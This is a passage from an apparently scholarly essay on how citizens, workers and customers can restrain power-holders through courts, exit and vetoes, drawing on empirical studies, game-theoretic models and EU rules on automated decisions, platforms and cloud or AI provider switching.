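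Priest and Klein went further and argued that nobody could infer anything about the law or the judges from success rates. Klerman and Lee think this is wrong in many plausible settings. Priest and Klein had inferred from a trial rate of 1% that 99% of American disputes settled, but judges end many cases on motions, without a trial. The American settlement rate is nearer two-thirds, and elsewhere it is often 20% or lower. Selection is then only partial, so a difference in success rates between two courts, or between one court's early and late years, can still tell us something about the law or the judges.

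In disputes with a power-holder, the direction of the bias is fairly predictable. A government department or a large company often has more at stake than the person opposing it, because losing might set a precedent, and it usually knows its own files better. Priest and Klein's model implies that the side with more at stake will win more of the cases that are tried, because it settles the ones it would lose. Models in which one side is better informed generally imply the same for that side, for the same reason.

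In the earlier example, the tribunal would uphold 48 of the 80 challenges. If the agency concedes 40 of those 48 before the hearing, the tribunal hears 40 cases and upholds 8. The success rate drops from 60% to 20%, although the same 48 people win. If instead a new fee deters everyone except 20 people with very clear cases, and 18 of them win, the success rate rises to 90%. But 30 fewer people get a remedy, so ranking tribunals by success rate would put these two in the wrong order.

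### Judges and weakening governments

Besides the selection of who brings cases, the judges' own reasons for ruling as they do create another difficulty. *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (Helmke, 2002) studies this problem in Argentina, using 7,562 votes by supreme court justices in 932 cases between 1976 and 1995. In each case, the government was a party or someone was disputing one of its decrees.

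Argentina's constitution gave Supreme Court justices tenure for life, but in practice new rulers replaced their predecessors' judges. The military replaced the whole court after the coup of 1976, and so did the elected government of Raúl Alfonsín in 1983. His successor Carlos Menem enlarged the court in 1990, which helped him appoint six of its nine members. Justices had lasted 5.6 years on average since the Perón era, compared with 16.3 years in the United States.

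Helmke argues that judges without secure jobs will rule against a government once they expect it to fall, contrary to the usual view that they will not rule against it at all. The government that appointed them has little reason to punish them, but the next one might, and they can improve their chances of keeping their jobs by ruling against the current government before it falls. She calls this strategic defection.

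Votes against the government mostly became more common as it weakened. Under the military, they averaged 36% in the years through 1980, then reached 48% in 1982 and 46% in 1983, when the regime was visibly failing. Under Alfonsín, the share rose from about 37% to 47% in his last two years, when hyperinflation and strikes had wrecked his popularity. Under Menem, it fell from 40% in 1993 to roughly 25% in 1994 and 1995, when he was heading for re-election at the end of his first term.

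Helmke checked whether new judges or new kinds of case could explain the rise. Only four justices served both before and during the military's decline, and their probability of voting against the regime in disputes over its own decrees rose by 41 percentage points. In habeas corpus cases, where someone asks a court to examine a detention, none of the 11 votes in 1981 went against the regime, compared with 69% of the 39 votes in 1982. The disappearances had begun years earlier, so the change is hard to attribute to the regime becoming more lawless.

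The evidence on Alfonsín is weaker. When Helmke controls for each type of issue separately, the effect of his last two years is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It becomes significant again, at six percentage points, when she merges the issue types that tended to go against the government into one category. Votes against his decrees had also jumped in 1986, before his government was supposed to be weakening.

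On Helmke's account, judges in Buenos Aires grew bolder in defending citizens in 1982 because they were adjusting to a different power-holder, and their boldness would have disappeared if the generals had recovered. A researcher counting rulings at the time would have seen only the growing boldness. Citizens could still make use of it, and Helmke suggests that social movements might do well to litigate at such moments, if only to speed up a change that is already coming. But influence that appears only when a power-holder is losing power does not protect citizens from one who is secure.

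Helmke says that a court of this kind is "completely captured" while the government is secure. Her own figures suggest less than complete capture, since the junta lost more than a third of the votes even in its strongest years. Many of those losses may have been on matters it cared little about, because in disputes over its decrees it lost none of the 16 votes in 1977 and 1978 and no more than a quarter in any year before 1982. But it presumably wanted to win at least some of the cases in which it appealed against a defeat in a lower court, and there it lost between 37% and 68% of the votes in every year up to 1981 that had more than a handful of votes.

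### Which rulings are better evidence

If success rates mislead because of who sues and when judges dare, some rulings should be better evidence of influence than others. A ruling against the power-holder is better evidence when the power-holder is secure, because the judges then have no successor to please. It is also better evidence when it concerns something the power-holder cares about, such as its own decrees, its budget or the prosecution of its allies, because even a domineering government may not mind losing a dispute over customs duties. The power-holder also has to comply with the ruling. Helmke's data record how justices voted, and a vote in a habeas corpus case doesn't establish that the prisoner was released.

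Even when a fully secure ruler loses an important case and obeys, goodwill may be the reason, since he may believe in obeying. Compliance is stronger evidence against goodwill when the ruler first tried to avoid it, by delaying, appealing or attacking the judges, and then gave way. Counting rulings cannot show why anyone gives way to a court without an army, because the answer depends on what backs the court.

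An observer can also correct the denominator by judging decisions independently, as the malpractice study's experts judged claims without relying on the verdicts. Reviewers could take a random sample of an agency's decisions, challenged or not, work out how many were wrong, and check whether anybody corrected them. This would estimate the 43 in 1,000 directly. It would take far more work than reading the tribunal's annual report, and reviewers would need files that a hostile agency would refuse to open, so the method only works with power-holders who are at least moderately cooperative.

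### Influence or restraint

Even if the whole chain works, a claimant wins only if the decision broke a rule that the forum enforces. Her dislike of the decision is not a ground for reversing it. Ingham's objection to Pettit, which involves two citizens and three policies, bears on this limit.

In Ingham's example, the government abandoned policy *x* because the second citizen came to support it. Her change of mind ended the two citizens' shared norm of fair opportunity, and only that norm had kept the government from choosing *z*.

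Ingham considers banning this with an extra rule, under which policy should move from *x* to *z* only if some citizen has gained a reason to prefer *z* or lost every reason of some kind for preferring *x*. Nobody in the example has done either, because the second citizen's new norm favours *x* over *z*, just as her old one did. A government could obey the rule here by keeping *x*. But his theorem shows that this won't always work, because with three or more policies the rule and the shared norms must sometimes conflict unless there is a dictator.

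The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers voting rules that choose among three or more options, any of which could win. If voters can never gain by misstating their preferences under such a rule, then the rule makes one voter a dictator. The second citizen would likewise have gained by hiding her change of mind and continuing to profess the fair-opportunity norm. This suggests that the norms people invoke in public may be a poor guide to what they believe.

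Ingham doesn't think this refutes Pettit. He finds the extra rule less compelling than equality or the requirement to respect shared norms, and would rather give it up. Pettit could also avoid the problem by letting control depend on what people prefer and how strongly, as well as on the norms they accept. Before any mathematics, Ingham makes a simpler point that may be more damaging. Pettit promises a direction of policy that everyone is disposed to accept, but his model ensures only that the direction breaks no norm that everyone accepts. A policy could pass that test even if every citizen rejected it, each for a different reason. Ingham compares these citizens to a student who accepts the university's rules on marking but not the mark.

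Courts and tribunals are in much the same position as the shared norms. Suppose residents of one district prove that a council broke the law by funding a library in another district but not the one in theirs. The council responds by closing both. The residents noticed, sued, won and secured compliance, but they still have no library. The ruling removed the council's preferred option, so the council took its second choice, which happened to be the worst one for the residents.

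A good record of successful challenges is therefore strong evidence of restraint but weaker evidence of influence. Challengers have some influence, because a decision is overturned only if somebody objects. But this influence covers only decisions that break a rule, and it affects only what the power-holder may not do. Republicans who are content with reliable rules may ask for nothing more. Anyone who wants to know whether people get what they want also has to check whether the claimant would have chosen the new decision over the old one.

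### Automated decisions and platforms

European Union law now gives people several rights against decisions made by software or online platforms, and the chain helps show where each one stops.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It forbids these decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice broadened what counts as an automated decision. It held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as one if a lender relies heavily on the score.

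The right to contest a decision under Article 22 is weak because the human who intervenes works for the organisation that made the decision and isn't obliged to change anything. Anyone who wants an independent review must complain to a data protection authority or go to court, which few people will do over one refused application. An organisation can also try to avoid the article by having an employee approve what the software recommends, although approval without real consideration should not be enough.

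Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions, because it doesn't require that the software acted alone. It applies to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. If a decision based on one of these systems significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so it is of limited use until those rules apply. Article 86 also gives only a right to an explanation. A good explanation gives a rejected job applicant a better basis for a challenge, but the applicant must find the channel, forum and remedy in another law, such as discrimination law.

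The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, goes furthest in letting people contest decisions. A platform that removes a post, hides it or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. Except for small firms, it must also run a free complaints system that stays open to the user for at least six months after the decision, and it may not let software alone decide complaints. If the complaint fails, or if the user skips it, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if it loses.

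These provisions deal seriously with notice, reasons, cost and independence. But the certified bodies cannot impose a binding settlement. The platform must engage with them in good faith and may then decline to follow their recommendations, so a user who wants an enforceable order still needs a court. In the earlier example, the platform sets the last share in the chain. If a new owner sets it to zero, the product is zero however high the other shares are.

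The Act requires platforms to report how many disputes went to these bodies, how they ended and how often the platform carried out the decision. That is more than most governments publish about their own tribunals, but the figures need careful interpretation. A high reversal rate could come from independent-minded reviewers, careless moderation or users who bring only their clearest cases. If a body finds for the user whenever a platform fails to send it the disputed post, the reversals will also include moderation decisions that may have been correct. A platform could also comply in nearly all routine disputes, such as those over holiday photographs, while refusing in the few that affect its advertising revenue or its owner's politics. An overall compliance rate would hide this, so the useful figure is the rate in disputes where the platform had a strong reason to refuse.

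## Leaving for an alternative

A user whose platform ignores a ruling in her favour can still close her account and move to an alternative, as long as one exists. She doesn't need a tribunal or evidence that anyone broke a rule.

The economist Albert Hirschman compared exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, as when customers stop buying or members resign. Voice means staying and complaining to the managers, their overseers or anyone else who will listen. Hirschman thought that economists overrated exit, while political thinkers too often treated it as desertion. Milton Friedman had praised school vouchers because they would let parents express their views directly, by withdrawing their children. Hirschman replied that telling the school what they thought might be more direct.

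His better-known claim is that exit weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. When state schools get worse, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve them move their children to private schools. But he also argued that managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could leave, as long as the threat is credible.

### The republican case for exit

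In *Exit Left*, Taylor (2017) uses the second claim to criticise other republicans, who he thinks rely too much on voice and constitutional checks. He prefers Adam Smith's view that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers does not depend absolutely on any one of them. In Pettit's variant of his own passport example, a drinker gives someone else the key to the alcohol cupboard. Taylor supposes that the drinker could choose from many competing keepers and drop any who did the job badly. The drinker would then hardly need to complain, because keepers would have to serve him well or lose his business.

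Taylor says exit restrains a power-holder only if people are legally free to leave, have the means to leave, and would hurt the power-holder by leaving. A right to divorce is little use to a woman with no income and nowhere to live, and her husband could even use that right to threaten to leave her penniless. Taylor therefore wants the state to help people leave, for example with shelters, retraining, relocation vouchers and a basic income.

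Taylor accepts that making exit easier can hurt the most vulnerable at first, because better-off people leave and stop complaining on everyone's behalf. If exit keeps getting easier, the vulnerable can leave too, and they may end up safer than when everyone was stuck. He doubts that everyone can be kept in. American parents have a constitutional right to choose private schools and to move to another district, so the realistic alternative to exit for everyone is exit only for the rich.

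Taylor generally opposes strengthening voice directly, through works councils or labour regulation, because it gives officials and other agents discretion they may abuse. But he admits that the officials who decide who gets benefits or enforce competition law need discretion too, so exit has less of an advantage here than it seems. Subsidies also can't guarantee that the power-holder will mind when someone leaves.

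### Exit, voice and loyalty as a game

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between a government and a citizen. Before the game starts, the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, such as money or a civil right. She can respond in three ways. If she exits, she gets *E*, the value of her best alternative compared with accepting the loss. If she stays and accepts the loss, she gets 0. Clark and colleagues call this loyalty, though it requires no affection. She can also use voice, such as by protesting or lobbying, which lowers her payoff by *c*.

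If she uses voice, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between exit and loyalty. The government values her loyalty at *L*, which covers whatever it would lose if she left, such as her taxes, vote or investment.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She exits at once | *E* | 1 |
| She accepts the loss at once | 0 | 1 + *L* |
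| She complains and the government gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains, the government ignores her and she exits | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She complains, the government ignores her and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

The solution starts from the last move, when she chooses whether to exit or stay. She has lost *c* either way, so she exits only if *E* is above 0. The government can predict this. If *E* is 0 or less, she will stay even if ignored, so the government gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and only *L* by giving way. If *E* is above 0, she will leave if ignored, and the government will get 1. It then gives way only if *L* is above 1.

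The government therefore gives way only if *E* is above 0 and *L* is above 1. Clark and colleagues call a government dependent on a citizen if *L* is above 1, and autonomous otherwise. The table below shows three cases, with *c* at 0.2.

| *E* | *L* | Government gets by giving way / ignoring her | Citizen gets from voice / exit / loyalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 / 1 | 0.8 / 0.3 / 0 | She complains and wins |
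| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 1 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0 | She leaves |
| −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.5 | −0.2 / −0.1 / 0 | She submits |

When *L* falls from 1.5 to 0.6, her alternative is as good as before, but the government would rather lose her than give back what it took. She leaves without complaining, because complaining would lower her payoff by 0.2 and achieve nothing. When *E* is −0.1, the government needs her as much as in the first case, but she has no better alternative and the government knows it.

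An alternative can also be so good that she doesn't bother to complain. If *E* were 0.9 and *L* were 1.5, the government would still give way to a complaint, but she would get 0.8 by complaining and 0.9 by leaving. Clark and colleagues think this is why some wealthy parents send their children to private schools even though they could force state schools to improve. This is Hirschman's better-known claim, and here it doesn't depend on any assumption about who cares most.

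The game's conclusion that voice is useless without exit sounds stronger than it is, because Clark and colleagues define exit very broadly. It includes voting for the opposition, moving money and working less. Workers who strike but keep their jobs have arguably exited in this sense. The conclusion then means only that a selfish government ignores people who can't withhold anything it needs. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that people must be able to move to another country or employer.

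### Power that nobody needs to use

The government has no reason to take a benefit that it knows it will have to give back. Clark and colleagues therefore add an earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. If it doesn't, the citizen keeps 1 and the government gets *L*. They also assume that the citizen's complaints lower the government's payoff.

Suppose this cost is 0.1 in the first case from the table. If the government takes the benefit, she complains and it gives way, which leaves it with 1.4. If it leaves her alone, it gets 1.5. If her alternative were so good that she would leave without complaining, the government would get only 1 by taking the benefit. So a dependent government never takes the benefit from someone with a credible exit, only from people who can't leave. An autonomous government takes it from anyone.

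Under full information, nobody complains in this version of the game, because the powerful don't need to and the powerless know it won't help. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family whose motto is *Esse, non videri* ("To be, not to be seen") and who reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s.

Clark and colleagues argue that open conflict happens only when citizens lack power or the government misjudges what they want. Studies of protests and lobbying therefore miss many of the people with the most influence. If citizens can also misjudge the government, some will complain because they wrongly think it depends on them.

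The government in the game has no goodwill, since it always takes the benefit when doing so is profitable. Suppose one government would feel guilty about taking it, and the guilt would lower its payoff by 1.2. It values its citizen's loyalty at 1.5, and her *E* is −0.1. Taking the benefit would give it 1 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, which is less than the 1.5 it gets by leaving her alone, so it leaves her alone. A second government feels no guilt and also values its citizen's loyalty at 1.5, but her *E* is 0.3, so it leaves her alone too.

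These two citizens look the same to an outside observer because both keep what is theirs and neither complains or leaves. But if a government that felt no guilt replaced the first citizen's government, that citizen would lose the benefit and have to accept the loss. A record of good treatment without complaints or departures therefore can't show whether a citizen's benefit depends on the government's guilt.

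Even the second citizen could lose her benefit to a spiteful government. If the government got an extra 0.6 from hurting her, it would take the benefit, because it would get 1.6 instead of the 1.5 it gets by leaving her alone. She would then leave and get 0.3. So a credible exit guarantees her 0.3 whatever the government wants, but she keeps the full benefit only if that extra payoff is less than 0.5.

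### East Germany in 1989

Clark and colleagues use East Germany to show how easily observers can mistake a dependent government for an autonomous one. For most of the postwar period, East Germans complained little in public, and most observers thought that the Communist regime was stable and hardly needed their support. But the regime needed its citizens to keep the economy going, so it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them from leaving. In the game's terms, *L* was high, but the Wall kept *E* below 0.

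In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Large protests followed in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the regime eventually opened the Wall. A survey of East German complaints in 1988 would have found few, though the regime already depended on its population.

The border probably doesn't explain all of this. Mikhail Gorbachev had also abandoned the Soviet policy of using troops to protect allied governments, which made protest less dangerous. Many of the Leipzig protesters chanted "We're staying here". They may have had more influence because other people were leaving, but the game has only one citizen, so it can't represent how one person's exit strengthens another's voice.

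### When nobody can leave

Hirschman thought that people complain more when they have fewer chances to leave. The game excludes this effect by assuming that citizens have already solved the problem of organising. In practice, having no way out may lead them to organise.

Suppose a dictator plans to raise the price of water fivefold. People can't stop drinking, and few can move somewhere with cheaper water. Each person therefore has a strong reason to join a protest that might succeed, and once enough people have joined, others may decide that joining is worth the risk. People who have lived in the same place for years are also more likely to know and trust each other.

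The dictator may not know how much people can bear. If he doubles the price and sees neighbours starting to hold meetings, he may not raise it further. Even a ruler who only wants revenue has reason to listen if high charges would ruin the people who pay them. On this account, people have most influence when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, leaving is too hard for most people to threaten it, but enough of them can leave to weaken any protest.

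Taylor's account has a similar dip in the middle, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to make leaving easier or harder. There is a strong case that being trapped helps people organise, but it is weaker evidence of robust influence. A ruler who learns that his subjects are suffering has reason to change course only if he cares about them or if their suffering harms his own interests. If he doesn't care, they still need to be able to withhold taxes, work or obedience, which Clark and colleagues would count as a form of exit.

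*Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar, 2006) finds another way a mediocre alternative can do harm. In its model, the governments in a federation all gain from cooperation, but each is tempted to cheat a little. They can't observe cheating directly, so they punish each other when results look bad enough. Punishment hurts everyone, and the fear of it keeps cheating low. But if a member would rather leave than sit through a punishment, the threat no longer works.

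Suppose membership is worth 10 in normal times but only 4 when a punishment begins. Milder punishments could raise the 4 to at most 6, but members would then cheat more, which would lower the 10. If leaving is worth 3, nothing changes. If it is worth 5, members have to soften the punishments to keep anyone from leaving, so they all lose some of the benefit of cooperation. If it is worth 7, no punishment is mild enough, so the federation breaks up and everyone gets 7 instead of 10. Members gain from being able to leave only if leaving is worth more than 10.

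Bednar's result is about governments that punish each other, so it doesn't apply directly to people facing a ruler, but it may apply to people who have to act together against one. Workers on strike lose wages, and a strike may collapse if each of them can find a slightly worse job elsewhere. An observer who looked at one worker at a time would count those jobs as protection for all of them.

### Switching rates, switching costs and the quality of the alternative

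Researchers and regulators often measure exit by how many people switch. This is a poor measure of influence, because switching is rare both when people are trapped and when a provider that depends on them treats them well. A high switching rate could mean that people are using their freedom to leave, or that the provider doesn't care whether they stay.

Switching costs include fees, lost time, retraining and the risk of a gap in service. They are a useful sign of how much influence customers have, since a company can't lower them just by being pleasant. But low switching costs don't help if every alternative is bad. For example, a customer may be able to change banks in ten minutes, only to find that the new bank has the same charges.

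The quality of the best alternative matters most. Suppose that a customer's current service is worth 10 to her and the best alternative is worth 7, but switching would reduce that by 2. She won't switch today, because she would end up with 5. She would switch if her provider cut the service until it was worth only 4. However hostile the provider becomes, she can still get 5, as long as it can't make switching harder or the alternative worse. If her provider owned its main rival, or if one government controlled every company in the market, she would need separate estimates of the 7 and the 2.

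She might also get more than 5 if the provider needs her business. None of these measures can show this, because it depends on how much the provider loses when people leave. A better test is to change people's right to leave and see what happens to those who stay.

### Changing jobs without the employer's permission

Migrants make up almost the whole private workforce in the United Arab Emirates. Until 2011, each depended on one employer for a visa. Even after a contract ended, a worker could not join another firm without a certificate that the old employer did not object. Workers without one had to sign again with the same firm or leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly charged large fees for the certificate. In January 2011, the government let workers change jobs without it once their contracts had expired.

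Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, used this reform to study how much power firms had over migrant workers. Contracts normally lasted three years, so it was close to chance whether a worker's contract ended shortly before or shortly after the reform. They compared how pay changed in the two groups around the time their contracts ended.

An earlier version of the research, *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market* by Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), matched monthly payroll records to government data on contracts. When a contract ended after the reform, the worker's real earnings rose by more than 10%. The monthly rate at which workers changed employers at the end of a contract more than doubled but stayed below one percentage point. Workers also became more likely to stay with their firms, mainly because fewer left the country.

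The gains therefore went largely to workers who didn't change jobs, as we would expect if employers raised pay to keep them. Goodwill is an unlikely explanation, since the gains came just when workers' contracts allowed them to move, and one employer complained in the press, "We used to have control over them". The switching rate rose only slightly from a very low level, so someone who looked only at that rate might have concluded that the reform had failed.

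The reform didn't give workers full market pay. Naidu and colleagues estimate that existing migrants were earning about 56% of what an additional worker's output was worth, and that the reform raised this to at most 73%. It also gave no new protection to workers in the middle of a contract, whose employers could still refuse them permission to change employers.

People who hadn't yet migrated did worse, because firms hired fewer new workers from abroad and paid them less at the start. The evidence on hiring is weaker than the evidence on pay, but a fall in hiring makes sense because firms could no longer profit as much from keeping new recruits later.

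### Divorce without the other spouse's consent

Americans who wanted a divorce often used to need their spouse's consent or proof in court of a fault such as adultery or abuse. California changed its law in 1969 so that either spouse could end the marriage alone, and many states followed. Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, compared 37 jurisdictions that made this change with 14 that had made it earlier or not at all. Because the reforms came in different years, the study could separate the law's effect from nationwide trends.

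They found that women's suicide rates fell by an average of about 8% over the twenty years after reform, after adjusting for economic and social differences. The fall grew slowly, reaching about 16% after nineteen years or more. They found no clear effect on men. Suicide rates had not been falling faster in the reforming states before the reform, and women aged 25 to 65 accounted for most of the decline, as one would expect if marriage law was the cause.

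The evidence on violence comes from household surveys in 1976 and 1985. The share of couples in which a husband had been violent towards his wife fell by 1.7 percentage points in states that had reformed and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The gap of about 4.3 points (after rounding) is roughly a third of the average rate. But 31 states had already changed their laws by 1976, so for most of the reforming states the "before" survey came after the reform. The homicide evidence is even weaker, because although killings of women by their partners fell by about 10%, Stevenson and Wolfers warn that the decline may have begun before the laws changed.

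Some violent marriages must have ended in divorce, which would lower the rate of violence among couples who stayed together. Stevenson and Wolfers think this can't explain the whole fall in violence, because more than a tenth of couples reported violence, while divorces rose only slightly and temporarily. They infer that some husbands also became less violent because their wives could now leave. Clark and colleagues' extended game predicts this pattern, in which a power-holder behaves better towards someone who can leave, even if that person never does.

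That inference depends on knowing how much divorce increased. In *The Fragility of Estimated Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws on Divorce Rates*, Lee and Solon (2011) found that estimates of this increase changed greatly with the statistical method, and concluded that the laws' effect on divorce remained unclear. They also think this kind of comparison is less reliable when effects may build up over time, as the effect on suicide appears to. Their findings don't show that the estimated effects on violence and suicide are wrong, but they make it harder to say how much of the benefit went to women who stayed. The Emirati evidence is better on that point because it follows individual workers.

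### Staying because everyone else does

Sometimes nobody will leave on their own, although nearly everyone would be glad to leave together. Suppose each student at a university gets −1 from using a social media platform, and would get 0 if they all left or if it didn't exist. A student who left alone would get −3, because they would miss jokes and invitations. So every student stays, and the platform could make each of them worse off by nearly another 2 before anyone would leave on their own.

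The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his co-authors looked for this kind of trap among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram, using real payments to measure how much the students valued their accounts. On average, students wanted to be paid to deactivate an account if others kept theirs, which would normally suggest that they valued the platform. But on average they were willing to pay to have everyone deactivate, themselves included. The experiment involved only a temporary break, so it can't show how many students would want the platforms gone for good.

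Students on the platform have a credible exit as a group if they can coordinate, though none of them has one alone. A survey that asked each user only about leaving alone would not detect it. Once some students leave, the others have less to lose by following, so a platform that has seemed secure for years could lose its users quickly. Letting people contact friends on the platform from a rival service would help more than making accounts easier to delete, because it would make leaving alone more worthwhile.

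### Switching between AI and cloud providers

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud services the right to switch provider or move their data to their own machines. A provider can't require more than two months' notice, and the transfer should then normally take no more than 30 days, although the provider can extend this to seven months if it shows that a faster transfer isn't technically feasible. Until 12 January 2027, the provider can charge no more than the switch costs it, and from that date it can charge nothing. Hosted AI models probably fall under the Act when companies sell them as cloud services.

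This makes one part of switching easier. A company that has built its products around one AI model may also have to rewrite its instructions to the model, test everything again and retrain its staff. If it has fine-tuned a provider's model on its own examples, it can probably take the examples but not the resulting model. And if the alternative is much worse, switching to it is a bad option even if the transfer is free.

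For AI, a good measure of that alternative is the best open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for others to download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has put the average lag between such models and the best closed ones at months rather than years. If the lag were six months, a customer could fall back on roughly what the best provider offered half a year ago. A closed provider that became hostile could make its own service worse, but it couldn't delete copies of a rival's model that people had already downloaded. Access to future open-weight models is less certain, because it depends on developers continuing to publish them.

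The lag is an average over tests, and how much it matters depends on the work. Someone who uses AI to summarise letters may lose nothing by switching, while a security team that needs the strongest available model may find even a short lag unacceptable. Test scores also don't measure whether people will accept a substitute. Users protested, for example, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so a customer who leaves an AI company may end up depending on a cloud company instead.

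A business could measure how easily it can leave its AI provider by moving one real task to another provider's model every year and recording the time, the cost and the loss of quality. If the move fails, the business finds out while its current provider is still treating it well.

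## Blocking a decision with a veto

A veto lets its holder stop a decision without persuading the power-holder or leaving, although it doesn't let the holder choose what happens instead. Being able to replace an AI provider, by contrast, gives a business no say in what the provider does. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses "veto player" for any person or body that has to agree before the status quo can change.

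How much influence a veto gives depends on what happens after it is used, although it looks like the most dependable of the three features because a single "no" is enough.

### What a power-holder can get past a veto

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes on public spending. In their model, an official, such as a school superintendent, wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a budget. Voters can accept or reject it but can't propose another. If they reject it, the district gets a default set by law, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

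The same logic applies with one power-holder and one veto-holder. Suppose the possible policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, the power-holder wants 1, the veto-holder wants 0.3, and each prefers whichever policy is closer to what they want. If the default is 0, a veto leaves the policy 0.3 away from the veto-holder's ideal. She will therefore accept anything up to 0.6, which is also 0.3 away. The power-holder offers 0.6 because she would veto anything higher.

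| Default | Highest policy she will accept | Outcome | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

Without her veto, the outcome would be 1 in every row. With it, she ends up exactly as far from her ideal as she would be under the default. If the default is already 1, the veto changes nothing. She would welcome any lower policy, but the power-holder has no reason to offer one.

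So a veto protects its holder against change from the default, but doesn't by itself shape outcomes. Her preferences can still affect the outcome, depending on the default. When the default is 0, a shift in her ideal from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the outcome from 0.6 to 0.4, because the power-holder needs her agreement to move away from a default he dislikes. When the default is 0.5, the same shift doesn't change the outcome.

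This protection doesn't depend on goodwill. A kind power-holder might offer her 0.3 and a selfish one will offer 0.6. Neither can leave her worse off than the default while her veto holds, though she could lose the kind one's extra generosity.

A bad default strengthens whoever makes the proposals. Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a replacement that costs more than any of them wants. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubt that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget from scratch, would restrain public spending. Legislators who are unwilling to close an agency may approve almost anything it asks for.

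The 1978 article also proposes a test of the model but does not carry it out, so its support for the model is theoretical. Oregon school districts needed voters' approval each year to spend more than a legal limit based on their 1916 spending, and in many districts that limit was zero. If the model is right, those districts should have larger budgets than similar districts with a high limit.

The model assumes a single vote and an official who knows exactly what voters will accept. A veto-holder who expects a better offer next month might refuse 0.6 today. She would do even better if she could make the proposal herself. With a default of 0, she could propose 0.3, and the power-holder would accept it because it is closer to 1 than 0 is. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) thinks this is why American presidents have less power over legislation than people suppose.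 Congress writes the bill and the president can only accept or reject it, which is why presidents keep asking for the power to veto single items.

### Preventing and initiating

The sociologist James Coleman measured the two sides of this separately. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, asked how much power a voting body's rules give each member to prevent action and to initiate it. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, sets out the formulas. With *n* members, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to divide them between yes and no. Let *ω* be the number of divisions in which a proposal passes, and *η<sub>i</sub>* the number of those in which it would fail if member *i* switched to no. Then

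$$\text{power to prevent} = \frac{\eta_i}{\omega} \qquad\qquad \text{power to initiate} = \frac{\eta_i}{2^n - \omega}$$

Suppose that three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. It passes in three of the eight ways they can vote: when all three vote yes, when only the first and second do, and when only the first and third do. The second and third can't pass it without the first, because together they have only 50 votes.

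The first shareholder could defeat the proposal in all three cases, so her power to prevent is 3/3, or 1. Each of the others could defeat it in only one, because when all three vote yes, either of the smaller two can switch to no without changing the result. The first shareholder could make the proposal pass in three of the five divisions in which it fails by switching to yes, and each of the others could do so in one.

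| Votes | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 49 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The last column gives the sensitivity defined earlier, assuming the other two shareholders are equally likely to vote either way. A proposal passes three times in four when the first shareholder favours it and never when she opposes it. *Voting Power* (2012) shows that Coleman's indices are also changes in the probability of an outcome, divided by the largest possible fall or rise in that probability.

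The first shareholder has a complete veto but can't pass anything alone. Leech's example is the United States in the International Monetary Fund, where the voting rules guarantee it a veto over certain important decisions but don't let it dictate them. The shareholder with 49 votes has no more power than the one with a single vote.

Vetoes also become less useful as more people have them. If ten members must all agree, each can always block a decision (a power to prevent of 1), but their vote alone can rarely get one passed (a power to initiate of 1/1,023). Coleman calculated that the original rules of the United Nations Security Council left it nearly unable to act.

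These figures describe only the rules. Coleman warned against using them as the basis for predicting behaviour, though they can contribute to a prediction. Under the same rules, if the shareholder with one vote is the first shareholder's brother and always votes with her, she controls 51 votes and the second shareholder has no power.

### Vetoes that add nothing

According to Tsebelis, a veto adds no constraint if its holder's preferences lie within the range of the other veto players' preferences. He describes such a player as "absorbed" by the others.

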